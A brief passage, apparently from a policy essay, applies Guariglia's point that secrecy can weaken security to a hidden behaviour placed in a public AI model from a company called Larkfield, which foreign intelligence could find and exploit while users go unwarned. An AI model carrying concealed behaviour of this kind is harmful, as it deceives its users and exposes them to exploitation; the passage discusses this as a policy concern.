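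Guariglia argues that secrecy can itself weaken security. When the government shares information about weaknesses, outside experts can fix them before adversaries find them. He was writing about cybersecurity in general, but the point applies to a hidden behaviour in a public model, which a foreign intelligence service might discover and exploit. Larkfield's users would then be exposed to two governments, and the company could not legally warn them about either.
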